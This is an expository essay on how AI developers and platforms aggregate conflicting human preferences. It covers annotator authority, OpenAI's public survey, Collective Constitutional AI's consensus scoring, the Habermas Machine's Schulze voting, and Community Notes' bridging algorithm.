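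Coyne finds the third role mostly in academic proposals. One is jury learning, which models each annotator separately and lets the developer decide which groups sit on the "jury" and in what proportions. Another prioritizes the groups the model has served worst so far in training, much as maximin does.

The choice between a sum and a bargaining solution matters mainly in this third role. If annotators disagree about the correct dose of a drug, the developer should find out who is right, perhaps by asking doctors, rather than look for a dose that balances their interests. If annotators are applying company policy, the developer can settle the disagreement by clarifying the policy. But if they disagree about whether a chatbot should take sides in a political controversy, there may be no expert to consult and no reason for the developer's opinion to prevail, so someone has to decide how much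 each person's wishes count.

Evidence about community standards falls in between. If 30% of people find a joke offensive, that share is the fact developers want to learn, and a simple count of a representative sample estimates it well. They must still decide whether the model should tell such a joke, and a welfare function could guide that decision.

Coyne argues that paid annotators have authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population, and probably only if the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions. Screening annotators for agreement with the developer makes the sample unrepresentative. In the three-response example, the minority disagrees with the majority about every pair, so a developer who shared the majority's views and screened this way would remove the whole minority, and maximin could not then protect them.

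Some of the disagreement among annotators may also come from unclear instructions, which lead people to answer different questions. InstructGPT's annotators had to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that they could not tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own values. Coyne recommends separate training data for each quality, with the developer deciding matters of style, suitable experts judging facts and a representative group settling political questions. The developer would still have to decide how much weight each quality gets in the final reward.

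### OpenAI's public survey

OpenAI surveyed the public on how its models should behave, but did not give participants authority over the outcome. Participants came from 19 countries, with about a third living in the United States. Each ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 prompts and explained their rankings. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public statement of intended behaviour, which *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, and disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

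OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a researcher read the responses and suggested changes, and a model checked whether people's written explanations supported them. In the other, a model proposed changes to the Spec and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the crowd's. The second method is closer to an average than to Nash welfare or maximin because it selects changes by overall agreement, but OpenAI names no welfare function. OpenAI focused on preferences shared across the crowd and left disagreement among participants to future research.

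Internal reviewers then accepted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. In Coyne's terms, OpenAI took evidence from the public but kept the authority. This is defensible because the reviewers considered risks that participants had not been asked about. But it also means the survey did not address the hardest part of the problem, which is what to do when large groups want opposite things.

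OpenAI suggests that future work could produce several defaults for different perspectives. Researchers have proposed other ways to avoid choosing one answer for everyone. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) groups these proposals by whether the model presents the range of reasonable views, follows a perspective it is given, or reproduces the frequency of each view in a population.

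None of these accounts shows whether any chatbot now in public use was trained under Nash welfare or maximin. The detailed descriptions of annotation that Coyne quotes from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind date from 2022, and the companies may have changed their methods since. Coyne also finds that technical reports often give only some of the reasons for such choices, or none. A company that reports no explicit rule may have one it hasn't published, or it may have none, since it can train a pooled reward model without choosing a welfare function.

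### A constitution chosen by a product

Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project did use an explicit rule in an experiment with public input. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults, chosen to be representative by age, gender, income and region, what principles an AI chatbot should follow. Participants proposed statements and voted on one another's through a website called Polis. After the researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, 275 statements remained.

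The researchers used the votes to sort participants into two opinion groups. They then scored each statement by its group-aware consensus:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_g P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

A statement's score is the product of the shares of each group that agree with it. If 86% of both groups agree, the score is 0.74. If 100% of one group and 72% of the other agree, the average share is still 86%, but the score is 0.72. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, as many as in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so the first statement would be included and the second would narrowly miss.

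The formula is Nash welfare with each group's agreement rate as its utility and zero agreement as the disagreement point. Agreement rates have an obvious zero and a common scale, so Huang and colleagues avoided two of the difficulties with utilities estimated from comparisons. However, the rule does not account for how strongly people feel. It also leaves out the exponents for population shares, so the smaller group counts as much as the larger one. With this cut-off, a statement could enter the constitution only if at least 72.3% of each group agreed, since neither group's rate can exceed 100%.

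The rule scores each statement separately, so the groups cannot trade. A principle that one group loves and the other rejects stays out, even if each group would accept the other's favourite in return for its own. That seems right for a constitution meant to express common ground, but negotiation might have produced a different list.

Most participants agreed with each other on most statements. The median score was 0.70, and on a typical statement the shares voting to agree and to disagree differed by about 75 percentage points. A simple average would therefore probably have selected many of the same principles.

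Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
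| Helpfulness rating | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 | 22 |

The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, with an older Claude model set at zero. The difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant, and the difference in harmlessness was barely significant. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including age, disability and religion. But its answers to opinion surveys were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of Americans in every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often, in keeping with the public's wish for impartiality.

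These results compare two constitutions, not two welfare functions. Nash welfare was used to select the principles but not in training, where an AI model compared answers using the principles and ordinary reinforcement learning followed. Both groups can support a principle such as "be impartial" while expecting it to lead to different answers, and the product of their agreement rates would not reflect that difference. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* later used the same scoring method in a tool that lets any community write a constitution for an open model.

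### Voting on common ground

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is a research system that helps groups find a statement they can all support. It succeeded the system that Bakker and colleagues used to compare welfare functions, and drafts and screens statements in much the same way. Participants then vote on the best drafts and write criticisms of the winner, and the system revises it.

The new system replaced welfare functions with the Schulze method, a voting rule that uses only rankings. It compares candidates two at a time, and a candidate that beats every other by a majority wins. If the majorities form a cycle, the method relies on the stronger ones to resolve it. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, 2026) prefer rankings because adding utilities requires comparing them across people and may reward exaggeration.

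The Schulze method is further from Nash welfare and maximin than a weighted sum is. In the three-response example, it picks A because 80% of people prefer A to either alternative. It would still pick A if the majority were only 51%, no matter how much the other 49% disliked A.

Despite this, minorities did well in practice. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), the original study with 5,734 participants, found that people preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and that discussion often brought their views closer together. Tessler and colleagues report that the first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, and that the revised ones gave minority opinions more than proportional weight. Much of this is probably due to the drafting, since the majority could choose only among candidates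 that the language model had written to accommodate everybody.

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that this result holds only on average and guarantees nothing to the minority in any particular group. They call the Schulze method "inherently majoritarian" and propose the proportional veto core instead. Under this standard, a group of 20% can block a statement if all its members prefer more than 80% of the possible statements to it, while for a group of 80% the threshold drops to more than 20%.

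Suppose A, B and C are kinds of statement, and a language model's drafts are 10% A, 60% B and 30% C. The minority can block A because it prefers 90% of the drafts to A, and the majority can block C because it prefers 70% of them to C. Nobody can block B, the compromise. But if the model writes all three kinds equally often, the minority prefers only 67% of the drafts to A and can no longer block it. The majority can now block B as well as C, so only A is left.

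The protection therefore depends on what the language model tends to write. Chooi and colleagues accept this and say that the distribution of drafts must be broadly acceptable to the voters. In their simulations, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that fell well short of their standard. Language models asked to write a common-ground statement directly usually did well, except when they were poorly matched to the population. Developers still use the Schulze method, for example to pick the winning statement in *Habermolt* (2026), where AI agents deliberate on people's behalf.

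### Rewarding agreement between opponents

Community Notes, on the social network X, is the largest of these systems and the only one that makes decisions for the public every day. Users write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X publishes a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, an approach called bridging.

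Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, describe the model at its centre, which predicts the rating that user $u$ will give note $n$:

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the general level of ratings and $i_u$ is how generous the user is. $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the positions of the user and the note on a line between two opposing camps, so their product is positive when both are on the same side. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), a note counts as helpful if $i_n$ is at least 0.40 and as unhelpful if it is −0.08 or lower. A note between these thresholds needs more ratings.

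Suppose the general level is 0.3 and the camps are at +1 and −1. Eighty users from one camp rate a note 1 and twenty from the other rate it 0, so the plain average is 0.8. If we ignore differences in generosity and the penalties that keep the fitted numbers small, the model fits these ratings with a midpoint of 0.5 and a strong lean towards the first camp. The note's helpfulness is the midpoint minus the general level, which is 0.2, so X does not publish it. A second note that averages 0.8 in both camps has a helpfulness of 0.5 and passes.

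This rule is closer to a weighted sum than to maximin, with each camp given half the weight however many of its members vote. A note that averages 1.0 in one camp and 0.6 in the other also has a helpfulness of 0.5, although both the product and the minimum would rank it below the second note. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) likewise describes a note's score as an average of ratings with the effect of viewpoint removed, in which every rater counts equally. The penalty on $i_n$ is five times the penalty on $f_n$, so the model tends to attribute ratings to viewpoint where possible, and X also rejects notes whose $f_n$ is too far from zero. Both features make the rule stricter towards one-sided notes.

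Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings from data that X released in June 2026. They found that people disagreed along a second dimension besides politics, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and the mainstream press. X had published 10.85% of all notes. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, it published 71.5% of those that caused little disagreement on the second dimension, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most.

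Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. But a model that places people on a single line cannot recognise agreement between people who share a political position but differ in their trust of institutions. The problem of drawing group boundaries recurs here, because a bridging rule rewards agreement only across the divisions its designers chose to measure.

Andreou and Sirivianos cite research finding that published notes reduce the sharing of the posts they correct. They also cite simulations in which small coordinated groups could influence which notes appeared and the algorithm suppressed many helpful notes.

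The same score could one day be used to train a language model. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes reinforcement learning from community feedback, in which a note's predicted helpfulness is the reward for the model that writes it. The model would then learn to write notes that opposing camps both accept, instead of notes that the average rater likes. It would have no incentive to bridge divisions that the score leaves out.
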